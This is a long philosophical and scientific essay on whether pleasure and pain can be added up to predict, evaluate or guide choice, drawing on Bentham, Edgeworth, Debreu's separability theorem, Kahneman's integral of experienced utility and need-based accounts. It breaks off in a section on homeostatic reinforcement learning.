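# Adding Up Pleasure and Pain: Whether Hedonic Valence Can Be Summed to Guide Action

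## What it means to add up pleasure and pain

Hedonic valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, treated as a quantity that is positive for pleasure, negative for pain and zero for a feeling that is neither. People often talk as if valences add up. When they say that a holiday was worth the flight, or that an evening was not worth the headache, they imply that the pleasant feelings can be balanced against the unpleasant ones. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about whether that balance is a real quantity and, if it is, what an agent should do with it.

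A simple example shows most of the difficulty in adding up pleasure and pain. A woman who has been walking in the hills since morning is tired and hungry and has a sore foot. She can walk another hour to a village with supper and a bed, or stop at the bare stone shelter beside her. Going on will hurt her foot and tire her further, but then she can eat and sleep. Stopping will ease her foot and legs at once but leave her hungry until morning.

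A domain is one need or source of feeling. The walker's hunger, her tiredness and her foot are three domains, and thirst, temperature and company are others. Intra-domain summation combines feelings that arise from the same need, usually at different times, such as hunger on the path and the pleasure of supper afterwards. Inter-domain summation combines feelings that arise from different needs, such as the pain in the foot and the pleasure of supper. A walker who decides by adding does both, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the other. Someone could think that two hours of pain in one foot can be added up, but that foot pain and hunger can't be added together.

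The simplest rule for doing both at once is a weighted sum:

V = Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢ · vᵢ(t)

Here vᵢ(t) is the valence in domain i during period t, wᵢ is a fixed weight for that domain, and the two sigmas mean "add over all domains and periods". Suppose the walker would feel as follows.

| Domain | Go on: next hour | Go on: evening | Stop: next hour | Stop: evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
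| Hunger | −2 | +4 | −2 | −3 |
| Tiredness | −2 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

With every weight at 1, going on totals −1 and stopping totals −3, so going on scores higher. Doubling the weight on the foot changes the totals to −5 and −4, so stopping scores higher, though the feelings in the table are the same. The formula allows feelings to vary with the state of the body, since v can take any value at any time, but it keeps the weight on each domain fixed.

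### Three claims about the sum

A theorist may use this formula to make any of three claims. The predictive claim is that agents choose, at least roughly, the option with the highest V. The evaluative claim is that V measures how well a life, or part of one, goes for the person living it. This is a claim about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". The normative claim is that an agent ought to choose the option with the highest V.

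None of these claims implies another. The walker might choose as the formula predicts while her life goes well or badly for reasons that have little to do with feeling, such as whether she has friends. Even if V measured her well-being exactly, she might still have a duty to stay at the shelter with an injured stranger. A formula that fits her ordinary choices might also, in an unusual case, give its highest total to an option that kills her, and few people would tell her to follow the formula in that case. Experiments on choice bear directly on the predictive claim but can at most supply premises for arguments about the other two.

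If "pleasure" just means whatever moves an agent to choose, the predictive claim is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. Some nineteenth-century writers came close to defining it this way. Herbert Spencer defined pleasure as "a feeling which we seek to bring into consciousness and retain there", and Alexander Bain identified pleasure and pain with motive. Sidgwick sets out both definitions in *Methods of Ethics*. It is safer to use two terms, "hedonic valence" for how an experience feels and "motivational value" for how strongly an option attracts or repels choice.

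There is good evidence that wanting a reward and liking it can vary separately. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments on rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. After experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two reward-related regions of the rats' brains, the rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they still showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when it was run into their mouths, and they could still learn to find the taste disgusting. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

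Facial reactions in rats are indirect evidence about feeling, but some human evidence is more direct. In one study that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to feel, and they reported that both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rated their liking for sugar and milkshakes at normal levels even when they were apathetic about getting them.

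Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that the split between wanting and liking is only apparent. In his view, a single specification of a reward accounts for both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion when it arrives, so genes need to specify each goal only once. This is a reasonable account of why wanting and liking normally occur together, but it does not explain the cocaine users, who were motivated to press but reported no pleasure. Because of cases like theirs, a sum of valence could mispredict choice even if feelings added perfectly.

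The confusion is easy to make because researchers often measure wanting by how hard a subject will work for something. According to *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023), such measures confound motivation with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A scale based on choices presumably measures motivational value until someone shows otherwise.

### A zero and a common unit

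Any two numbers can be added, but their sum may not measure anything. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, gives the example of the Mohs scale, which geologists use to rank minerals by hardness. Diamond is 10 on this scale, topaz is 8 and gypsum is 2, but diamond's hardness is not in any sense the sum of the other two. Sums of valence are meaningful only if the scale has at least a correctly placed zero and a unit that all the domains share.

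Misplacing the zero on a valence scale can change which option has the higher total when the options contain different amounts of experience, as when someone weighs a longer life against a shorter one. If one option offers a single episode of valence 6 and another offers two episodes of valence 4, the pair has the higher total, 8 to 6. But if a neutral feeling actually sits at the point marked 3, 3 must be subtracted from each episode. The single episode is then worth 3 and the pair is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the single episode ranks higher, even though the gaps between the feelings are the same. If both options had contained two episodes, the correction would have taken 6 from each total and left the ranking unchanged.

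Measurement theorists describe this as the difference between an interval scale and a ratio scale. An interval scale, such as Celsius, captures the relative sizes of differences. A ratio scale, such as grams, also has a natural zero, since zero grams means no mass. Two systems at 2°C do not have a total temperature of 4°C. As Nebel points out, the 4 is a sum of differences from the freezing point of water, and declaring the freezing point to be zero does not make it an absence of temperature. Likewise, declaring some mood to be neutral would not give pleasure a natural zero.

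Sidgwick held that adding up pleasures and pains requires a neutral point, which he called the "hedonistic zero". He treated pain as negative pleasure and argued that, because people continually pass from one to the other, they must be in the neutral state at least momentarily, unless every transition is abrupt. He rejected Epicurus's doctrine that freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, which would leave nothing above neutral to count. But he was not confident that anyone could locate the zero precisely. People are always more receptive to some pleasures than to others, and he conceded that placing each feeling exactly on a scale from perfect indifference is "at best an ideal".

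*Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) offers a more systematic way to look for the neutral point between pleasure and pain. It adapts John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard method for measuring strength of preference, which uses choices between gambles and yields an interval scale. The adaptation replaces probability with duration, so an hour with twenty minutes of feeling A and forty of feeling B corresponds to a gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. An episode of no duration has no value, so the neutral intensity is the one at which an episode of some length is worth the same as no episode. Fixing this zero point gives a ratio scale. The method requires the substantial assumption that duration works as probability does in the gambles, so that a stretch of feeling counts the same whatever comes before or after it.

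Adding pleasures across domains requires a common unit as well as a zero. Suppose one option brings gains of 3 in one domain and 1 in another, while a second option brings 1 and 2. The first option wins, 4 to 3. If a unit in the second domain turns out to be worth three units in the first, the gains become 3 and 3 against 1 and 6, and the first option loses, 6 to 7. Skyrms and Narens make a similar point about different people. If each person's scale has a natural zero but its own arbitrary unit, adding their pleasures is meaningless, though multiplying them is not. The same arithmetic applies to domains. In this example, the products are 3 and 2 before the change of unit and 9 and 6 after it, so the first option stays ahead. Multiplication gives this stable ranking only when all the values are positive, so it is little help when an option involves pain, such as a walker's sore foot.

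Changing a weight in the formula has the same effect as changing the unit of measurement. Tripling the weight on hunger, for example, changes V exactly as tripling the numbers for hunger would. The weights are therefore exchange rates between domains, and a theorist who sets them all to 1 has assumed a rate without defending it.

If nobody can find the zero or the rate, there could be several reasons. Simon Knutsson distinguishes whether definite amounts of happiness and suffering exist, whether anyone could know them, and whether anyone could measure them in a way that allows them to be summed. A walker who cannot compare the pain in her foot with her hunger may be ignorant of a fact about herself, or there may be no such fact.

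### Where is the neutral level of a life?

To evaluate choices that affect how long a life lasts, or whether there is one at all, a theorist needs a neutral level for whole lives. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, examines the candidates and finds that each fits some theories of well-being and excludes others. He uses "valence" for the goodness or badness of a whole life. The familiar thought that a good life is better than nothing lacks the usual kind of baseline, because nothing of the life remains when all of it is taken away. By contrast, when someone calls vinegar on their chips better than nothing, the baseline is a plate of plain chips. The last years of a life also have a baseline, which is the life without them.

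"Nothing" could mean never existing, but Brown doubts that existence can be better or worse for a person than a state in which that person doesn't exist. One could instead call a life good if it contains more good than bad, which suits Jeremy Bentham's additive tradition. This requires comparing the goodness of a pleasure with the badness of a pain, for example by asking whether an evening's drinking is more good than the next morning's hangover is bad. To Brown, this sounds suspiciously like asking whether a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft.

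Comparing amounts of pleasure and pain is an unreliable way to tell whether a life is good if pain counts for more, as some hedonists think. Suppose each unit of pain cancels two units of pleasure. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth 12 − 16 = −4, and a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth 1 − 4 = −3. If the larger amount decides, the first life is good and the second is bad, even though the first is worse. The theorist could reply that we should compare how good the pleasure is with how bad the pain is, rather than their amounts. But then she has to say when some pleasure is more good than some pain is bad, and her answer is circular if it is "when a life containing just those amounts is good".

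A third candidate for the neutral case is an empty life, such as one spent entirely in a coma. This gives the right result for the 12-and-8 life, which is worse than an empty one. It fails for anyone who thinks a painless life without pleasure is bad, unless they count the missing pleasure as something bad in that life. They must then say how much pleasure is missing.

Brown also considers definitions based only on how a life's value changes with its length. On such a definition, a life is good if making it longer always makes it better, and bad if making it longer always makes it worse. He proves that no definition of this kind can work for every theory of well-being. He imagines a set of lives, each of which has the same value however long it lasts, with lives at every whole-number level and no highest or lowest level. Moving every life up one level leaves the set unchanged, so a definition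 that uses only values and durations must classify all the lives alike. They cannot all be neutral, since some are better than others. They also cannot all be good or all be bad, because the levels extend without end in both directions, so zero cannot lie below or above all of them.

The obvious repair is to require that lives become equal in value as they become very short. Brown can then recover a zero if he slightly relaxes his conditions for one. The requirement suits a hedonist who totals pleasure and pain, because a very short life has room for very little of either. It rules out judging a life by its average pleasure, because a pleasant life and a dull one have different averages however short they are. An additive hedonist can therefore recover a zero more easily than many other theorists, provided that pleasure and pain already share a scale.

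### Separability and Debreu's theorem

Economists usually start from an agent's preferences, rather than from numbers, and ask when an additive scale would reproduce them. The central condition is separability. A group of components is separable if the ranking of options on those components does not depend on the level of the others. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, describes a diner who prefers a sandwich with cheese to one without, whether the meat is ham or beef, so cheese is separable from meat for this diner. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives a case where the condition fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle when she has none.

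A sum implies separability, because adding the same amount to both sides of a comparison cannot reverse it. A single real reversal like the commuter's therefore shows that no sum over those components fits the preferences. If the walker prefers salted nuts to bread when she has water, but bread to nuts when she has no water, she is not adding a fixed value for food to a fixed value for drink.

Debreu (1959) proved the converse in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*. Suppose that at least three components matter to an agent, that every group of components is separable from the rest, and that her preferences are complete, consistent and continuous (tiny changes in an option never make it jump in the ranking). Then there is a scale for each component such that she always prefers the option whose values on these scales have the larger sum.

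With only two components, separability does not guarantee an additive scale. Bergstrom considers preferences that follow x + y + xy², where x and y are amounts of two goods. These preferences are separable, because more of either good is always at least as good, whatever the amount of the other. The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If an additive scale existed, adding these two equalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides would show that (1, 2) and (8, 0) are equally good. But they score 7 and 8, so no additive scale exists. For two components, the requirement that such cancelling give correct results must therefore be imposed in addition to separability.

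Under Debreu's theorem, the additive scales for the components are unique, except that all of them can be stretched by the same factor and each can be shifted up or down by any amount. The theorem thus supplies the common unit that the walker lacked, because her trade-offs fix how much relief for the foot is worth how much food. It does not supply the zero, which makes no difference when the options have a fixed list of components. But the zero matters when the number of episodes differs, so the theorem does not settle the choice between one episode of 6 and two of 4.

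These conditions are hard for an agent with a body to meet. Bergstrom assumes that any level of one group of goods can occur with any level of the rest, but bodily states do not combine so freely. A person who has died of thirst, for example, cannot also be comfortably fed. Broome (2017), in *The Separability Theorems*, likewise cautions that the published proofs rest on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. A defender of addition can also answer apparent failures by redescribing the components. If the happiness of a virtuous person seems better than the equal happiness of a vicious one, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests counting desert as a further component. He regards additivity as a constraint on how to think systematically about value rather than a hypothesis that cases could refute. The walker could similarly count "nuts with water" as a single good. Redescription is legitimate,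 but each use weakens the predictive claim, because a theorist who can redefine the components after every choice can fit the sum to almost any choice.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that preferences can be represented on an additive scale, not that the scale measures felt pleasure. Bergstrom shows that preferences which follow the product (1 + x)(1 + y) also follow the sum log(1 + x) + log(1 + y), because taking logarithms turns products into sums without changing the order. Suppose the product measures how good the combination feels to someone. Her choices would fit an additive formula perfectly, but the quantity being added would be the logarithm of her pleasure. Nebel gives a similar warning about height. Ranking people by the logarithms of their heights gives the same order in any unit, but nobody concludes that a person has such a thing as the logarithm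 of their height. The cocaine users show that preferences can diverge even further from felt pleasure. If their choices had met Debreu's conditions, an economist could have built an additive scale from them that assigned a positive value to a dose they could not feel.

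## The additive view: one scale, summed over a life

Defenders of the additive view want to add up the feelings themselves, rather than numbers that an economist has inferred from choices. They start from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that a second hour of toothache makes an afternoon worse even if it hurts less than the first. The psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) hold that this rule has "the force of a logical principle". Averaging violates the rule, because an hour at −8 followed by an hour at −2 averages −5, which looks better than the first hour alone. Summing the two hours gives −10, which is correctly worse than −8.

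Other formulas pass this test too. A discounted sum, which gives later hours less weight, also implies that the second hour of toothache makes things worse. The toothache example is therefore not enough to justify a plain sum.

### From Bentham's list to Edgeworth's curve

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, laid out the arithmetic in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure or pain to the person who feels it depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Anyone judging an act must also consider the feelings likely to follow the first one. Bentham calls a pleasure fecund if more pleasures are likely to follow it, and pure if pains are unlikely to follow it. The last factor is extent, the number of people who feel the effects.

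To judge an evening's drinking, a Benthamite lists the pleasures and pains that occur during it and those that will follow from it, then subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. She counts the headache among the later pains, so she doesn't need a separate deduction for impurity. If the evening affects other people, she repeats the process for each of them and combines the results.

Bentham thought people come close to doing this when they see their own interests clearly, though he did not expect anyone to do it before every decision. His example was that buyers pay more for an estate the longer they can keep it, the surer they are of getting it and the sooner it becomes theirs. But he admitted that they never consider how intense the pleasures it brings will be, because that depends on what each buyer does with it. Land prices therefore give some support to his treatment of time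 and risk, but none to his treatment of intensity, the hardest of these quantities to measure.

*Measuring the hedonimeter* quotes manuscripts in which Bentham suggests a way to compare intensities. Two pains are equal if a man would as willingly escape one as the other, and a pleasure and a pain are equal if he would as willingly have both as neither. The second test gives the additive hedonist an answer to Brown's worry about the brick and the pillow, because a drinker can at least say whether she would take the evening and the hangover together or do without both. But the test infers the size of a feeling from a choice, and people's choices can fail to match their feelings.

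In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. He argued that all such increments are equal because a person could prefer one to another only if it were more pleasurable, and it would then contain at least two noticeable steps rather than one. This works only if people never prefer anything on grounds other than pleasure, which Edgeworth assumes in a parenthetical remark that "non-hedonistic action" either does not exist or has no bearing on his inquiry. Even so, he called the equality of the increments "a first principle incapable of proof".

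With this unit in hand, Edgeworth imagined a machine, the hedonimeter, that traces the height of a person's pleasure on a moving surface from moment to moment. The happiness between times a and b is the area between the curve and the zero line:

H = ∫ₐᵇ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the height of the curve at time t. To find the area under the curve, one cuts the period into very thin slices, multiplies the height of each slice by its width and adds the products. In Edgeworth's account, a pure egoist aims for the largest possible area from now into the infinite future. Edgeworth also wondered whether some hours hold more feeling than others because the mind runs faster. If so, a state with three increments at double speed would get six marks, and one with two increments at normal speed would get two. He thought such marks were vague, but perhaps no vaguer than the marks an examiner gives.

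If every noticeable increment of pleasure is equal, whatever its kind, then Edgeworth can also compare different kinds of pleasure. One noticeable step of relief in the walker's foot is worth one noticeable step of relief from hunger. But how finely people can tell feelings apart is a poor guide to how much the feelings matter. Someone might distinguish thirty degrees of cold and only five of loneliness, and it would not follow that the worst cold was six times as bad as the worst loneliness. Edgeworth himself conceded that the ability to treat units as equal across times and kinds of pleasure was "still imperfectly evolved". Later hedonists have not settled on a unit either. *SENSORY Welfare Hedonism*, a set of course notes from MIT, defines the pleasure in an episode as its duration in seconds multiplied by its intensity, but writes "???" for the unit of intensity and leaves it unspecified.

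### Deriving the integral

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, asked what conditions a sensible overall judgement of an episode should meet, without first assuming a unit of pleasure or pain. They proved that any judgement that meets these conditions adds up the episode's moments over time, as Edgeworth's area does.

They start with "instant utility", or moment utility, which is hedonic valence at a single moment. They assume only that a person can tell which of two moments feels better and which moments are neutral. To show that a neutral point can be real, they describe someone who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. After a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ, and they think there is a similar neutral point between pleasure and pain.

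A utility profile is a record of valence over an episode, like Edgeworth's curve. Stopwatch time replaces calendar time, so an hour of a given feeling counts the same in childhood as in old age. Two profiles joined end to end make a longer one. Kahneman and colleagues then impose three axioms:

1. Joining a neutral stretch to a profile does not change its total.
2. Raising the valence of any moment never lowers the total.
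3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that is better on its own makes the whole better.

The third axiom applies separability to time. If Monday's feelings are better than Tuesday's when we compare the two days alone, they remain better whatever the person feels on Wednesday.

The proof begins by cutting a day into at least three equal stretches, each with a single level of valence. Because of the third axiom, a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman, of the same family as Debreu's, supplies a scale for each stretch such that the better day always has the larger sum:

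V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

So far, a pleasant morning could still count for more than an equally pleasant evening. The first axiom rules this out. A good hour followed by neutral hours is worth the same as the good hour alone, and so is a good hour that comes after neutral hours. The position of the hour therefore makes no difference, and all the scales must be the same. Dividing this shared scale by the length of a stretch gives a value per unit of time, v, which is zero for a neutral feeling and, by the second axiom, never falls as the feeling improves. If tiny changes in feeling make only tiny changes in the total, thinner and thinner stretches turn the sum into an integral:

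Total = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

The order of feelings therefore does not affect the total. Only the time spent at each level of feeling counts, so a week that steadily improves has the same total as a week with the same feelings in reverse order. Many people prefer to eat dessert last, which seems to contradict this. Skyrms and Narens give the Benthamite reply that serving dessert first changes how much pleasure each course gives, so the diner is not comparing the same feelings in two orders.

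Kahneman and colleagues make the same move more generally. They note that whether a strenuous walk or a book is the better way to spend an afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, so activities are not separable. But they expect the morning's effect to show up in how the walk and the book feel, and the axioms apply to those feelings. This does not let the sum fit any choice, as the earlier redescriptions threatened to, because a psychologist can ask the walker how she feels. The third axiom still fails if the tennis changes the worth of the walk in a way that momentary valence doesn't capture.

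The theorem supports an evaluative claim, not a predictive one. Its creators do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern human action, and they apply their total only where "a separate value judgment" has made experience the right standard. Fryxell (2019), in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, later starts from preferences over experiences that last through time and derives an integral of the intensity of preference at each moment. This total differs from Edgeworth's, which sums feeling, when preference and feeling diverge.

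### Measuring intensity with a clock

The derivation also shows how to calibrate the scale. Suppose a patient rates one pain −8, another −5 and a pleasure +6. At first these ratings tell us only the order of the feelings and which side of neutral they fall on. The patient then judges that ten minutes of the first pain are exactly as bad as forty minutes of the second. If she judges by an integral,

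10 · v(−8) = 40 · v(−5)

so the first pain is four times as bad per minute as the second. Let the milder pain be worth −1 a minute, which makes the sharper one worth −4. Next she judges that twenty minutes of the pleasure would just make up for ten minutes of the sharper pain. The pleasure must then be worth +2 a minute, since 20 × 2 = 40.

Two comparisons have fixed all three values, up to the choice of unit, and a third can test them. Fifteen minutes of the pleasure should exactly cancel thirty minutes of the milder pain. If she says she would want twenty-five, no scale of this kind fits her judgements.

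Multiplying the ratings directly by duration gives −80 for ten minutes at −8 and −200 for forty minutes at −5, yet the patient found the two equally bad. Kahneman and colleagues allow direct use of the ratings under a further axiom, which the patient's judgements violate. It requires equal steps on the rating scale to be worth the same at every level, so that a step from −8 to −7 is worth as much as a step from −1 to 0, and v is a straight line.

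The method assumes that the patient uses the scale in the same way throughout. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this assumption is likely to fail across radically different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. This is a problem for totalling a whole life. Skyrms and Narens add that a real subject may be unable to compare some episodes at all, or may think that no length of mild discomfort is as bad as a minute of agony. In either case, we cannot weigh the two intensities against each other by trading off their durations.

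Researchers who compare pains in practice are sometimes more cautious than the theorem requires. *Short agony or long ache* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, 2024) discusses how to compare suffering that differs in both intensity and duration. It uses a framework from Welfare Footprint, an animal-welfare project, that estimates the time individuals spend in pain. The project has favoured keeping the time at each intensity separate until researchers better understand how the intensities convert. It can still rank most of its cases. If hens in one kind of barn spend less time in pain at every intensity than hens in another, researchers can tell which barn is better without converting between intensities.

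### One scale for every need

The 1997 theorem starts with one number for each moment. It assumes that the walker's foot, her hunger and her tiredness have already combined into a single feeling, so it does not justify adding across domains.

The best-known argument comes from Michel Cabanac, a physiologist who studied temperature and appetite. An animal can do only one thing at a time. It cannot drink at the river while sheltering from the cold in its burrow, so its brain has to weigh thirst against cold. Cabanac proposed that the brain uses pleasure as a common currency to compare them, and that animals and people act to maximise the sum of their pleasure. He tested this hypothesis by pitting one sensation against another.

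The need to choose supports only part of the additive view. An animal can compare its needs on a common scale and serve the strongest without adding anything. Addition can change the choice when one action serves several needs at once. For example, a sheltered spring might relieve 3 units of thirst and 3 of cold, while a river relieves 5 units of thirst. An animal that adds would go to the spring, while one that serves only its strongest need would go to the river.

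Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, gives reasons to expect such a scale. Pain, thirst, grief, fear and moods all have valence. When people decide by intuition, they imagine each option, respond to it with feeling and generally choose the one with the highest overall valence, unless an existing goal conflicts. Carruthers thinks "common scale" may be a better term than "common currency", because largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence. People can compare the size of a pleasure with that of a pain and trade one for the other, but he doubts that both lie on a single line with a midpoint. If he is right, subtracting pain from pleasure would require an exchange rate between them even within one domain.

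Carruthers is mainly concerned with what valence is. He argues that it represents adaptive value, meaning how good or bad something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. Imperativists hold instead that valence is a command, so that the unpleasantness of a pain amounts to "less of this!". If the command is about the world, an example would be a frightened hiker's urge to get away from a bear. Carruthers replies that the hiker's appraisal of the danger directly triggers running or freezing and also produces the unpleasant feeling, so the imperativist has mistaken one component of fear for another. If the command is about the experience of fear, then valence must refer to a mental state. That seems to require a lot of an animal as simple as a snail, though Carruthers grants that a very simple kind of reference might be enough. His stronger objection is that the command theory is incomplete.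 It leaves out the fact that valence reliably carries information about what is good or bad for an animal, which explains why brains came to rely on valence for learning and decisions.

The dispute matters for addition because one can sensibly add estimates of value, while it is less clear why two commands should combine into a third. Adding estimates can still count the same thing twice. If the walker's foot hurts and the injury also frightens her, both feelings may reflect the same damage. Carruthers also allows for unconscious valence. A total that included it might predict choices well, but it would not measure how the walker's day felt.

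The psychologist Amitai Shenhav argues in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that affect is the only value that drives action. Most models of choice assume that the brain computes a "cold" estimate of value, which feelings may inform or compete with. Shenhav asks where such estimates could come from if not from feelings, and how the brain would weigh them against feelings. He proposes a model without cold estimates, in which every situation a person can bring to mind carries some feeling, however faint. A scientist with a grant deadline may have in mind the satisfaction of submitting, the dread of being late, her growing hunger and an unread email. Each possible action would bring some of these situations closer and push others away, and on Shenhav's account she does what most improves the feelings she expects.

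Shenhav's scientist can hold several feelings from different sources at once, much as inter-domain summation requires. But outcomes weigh more with her when they seem near, likely or vivid, so missing Friday's deadline may move her more than winning the grant next spring, even if winning would feel better for longer. She is therefore not maximising Edgeworth's area, in which an hour of pleasure counts the same whenever it comes. The theory is economical partly because Shenhav defines affect broadly enough to include a mild liking for one's lunch. The cocaine users who worked for a dose they could not feel are hard for the theory to explain, unless they were pressing out of habit, which Shenhav leaves outside it.

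### A steering signal that is not pleasure

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a learning algorithm, accepts that one number steers thought and action but denies that the number is pleasure. In his model, the brain assigns a single signal to each thought. If the signal is positive, the thought persists and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. The signal attaches to thoughts rather than activities, so someone can have mixed feelings about the gym if the thought of keeping a New Year's resolution is positive and the thought of a cold, smelly room is negative. Byrnes calls this signal "valence", but it corresponds to motivational value, and he distinguishes it from hedonic tone, his term for how the moment feels.

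Byrnes treats the steering signal as a weighted average of hedonic tone and a guess that the brain has learned from experience. For example, a cold man thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. The climb is mildly unpleasant, say −2, but he has learned that sweaters help, so the guess is +5. With equal weights, the signal is (5 − 2) / 2 = +1.5, and he goes. The signal is positive even though he is feeling no pleasure. The weights vary with the situation. When someone is puzzling over mathematics, the guess determines nearly all of the signal, while hedonic tone dominates when someone thirsty has just tasted water.

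If Byrnes is right, a brain can act for the sake of later pleasure without adding up pleasure over time. During a massage, the learned guess moves towards the current level of hedonic tone. A longer massage brings the guess closer to that level but not above it, so the guess never becomes a total. Thoughts that usually lead up to a massage then acquire some of its value. Byrnes is tentative about this part of his theory, and gave perhaps a 30% chance that he would come to see it as importantly wrong within a year or two.

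### Wanting as a lifetime integral

The boldest version of the additive view makes the integral a definition of wanting. One proposal defines an agent's volition as the policy that maximises

W = ∫ (pleasure − pain) dt, from birth to expected death

and holds that no other ultimate value is necessary to explain behaviour. Its author wrote it as a step towards formalising "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

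Delayed gratification is the easy case for this definition. Half an hour of dental treatment at −6 totals −3, and if it prevents twenty hours of toothache at −3, it avoids a total of −60. Someone who integrates over her life therefore goes to the dentist, though she would stay at home if she looked only at the next half hour. The proposal can explain her choice without a special faculty of patience or willpower.

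Sacrifice is harder to explain. The proposed explanation is that social and moral thoughts produce internal rewards large enough to outweigh what the person gives up. This is plausible for a woman who gives her lunch to a hungry stranger and feels pleased about it all afternoon. But a soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save her friends might otherwise have lived another fifty years. At sixteen waking hours a day and an average of +1 per hour, she gives up 292,000 units. If she has two seconds left in which to feel proud, her pride must be more than 500 million times as intense as her average waking experience to outweigh that loss.

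A defender could answer that guilt would have ruined the life she gave up. For that to be true, the life would have to contain more pain than pleasure overall, and researchers could investigate whether this holds for people who hold back in such moments. Carruthers's account of decisions suggests a simpler explanation. When the soldier imagines her friends' deaths, the thought feels terrible now, and that is enough to move her without any prospect of pleasure for herself. On this account, valence still decides what she does, but through her present response to an imagined future, and her lifetime total may fall as a result.

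The proposal has two other ways to deal with behaviour that doesn't seem to fit it. Its author treats the integral as an ideal that real agents only approximate, so an addict's choices, for example, may simply be mistakes. The author also limits the theory to working reward systems, which excludes people who lack the will to act at all, because their reward systems are disordered. In response to experiments that separate wanting from feeling, the author argues that natural selection favours brains in which the two stay together. That may be mostly true, but Kahneman and colleagues point out that selection increases fitness and need not produce animals that maximise pleasure over time. For example, a parent who sleeps badly for years may leave more descendants than a contented person without children.

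### Can a hidden pleasure be tested?

Each of these replies may be true of some people, but together they leave very little that could count against the theory. Any choice can be explained as maximising the integral, if necessary by assuming an unseen reward, or else classed as an error or a symptom. The same problem appears in Bentham, who opened his book by declaring that pain and pleasure determine "what we shall do". He added that every effort to escape their rule only confirms it, so even a monk who fasts to prove him wrong must count as seeking pleasure.

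Byrnes avoids the difficulty by openly defining the signal by what it does. He therefore thinks that "we do what has positive valence" should sound almost like a tautology. We can still test whether the brain contains such a signal and how it arises. Defenders of a sum of pleasure cannot use this answer, because their claim is about how life feels.

Kahneman and colleagues show that testing whether people maximise pleasure requires measuring pleasure separately from choice. They describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock every time, so the next morning he is indifferent between them. He fails to maximise pleasure, but nobody could discover this by inferring his pleasures from his choices. Healthy people make a similar mistake when they choose by how they remember a pain. Kahneman and colleagues expect that, when tested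 against such evidence, the claim that people maximise experienced utility will turn out to be a good approximation in many situations and to "fail severely in others".

A researcher can use the same kind of test to check whether people are generous because of a hidden reward. The researcher asks potential donors, before they decide, how good they expect to feel after giving and for how long, and calibrates their answers against durations of other pleasures. The additive theory predicts that people give when they expect more pleasure from giving than from whatever else the money would buy them. If people who expect little pleasure give as much as people who expect a lot, pleasure is not the reason they give.

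## The need-based view: how good something feels depends on what the body lacks

The same stimulus can please or displease a person, depending on the state of their body. A warm bath feels wonderful to someone who has just come in from the snow and unpleasant to someone who has run ten miles in the sun. Cabanac named this dependence alliesthesia in 1971, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation".

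Cabanac (1991), in *Pleasure*, summarises evidence that people whose deep body temperature was low found moderate heat on the skin pleasant and cold unpleasant, while people who were too warm reported the opposite. The pleasure lasted only while the stimulus was helping them return to a normal temperature. Similarly, a flavour that was pleasant to hungry people became neutral or unpleasant once they were full. These people rated their feelings as well as making choices, so the findings concern hedonic valence and not only motivational value.

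Alliesthesia is compatible with adding up pleasures, which Cabanac himself did, because a weighted sum fixes only the weights and lets the feelings vary. Fixed weights would be hard to defend if thirst changed how good food is, because nobody could then value food without also knowing about drink. The most developed version of the need-based view predicts that thirst does change how good food is.

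### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that bring the most reward. The designer of such an agent normally decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the body instead. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is a single number for how far the variables are from their set points:

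D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. To find the drive, one takes the gap for each variable, raises it to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

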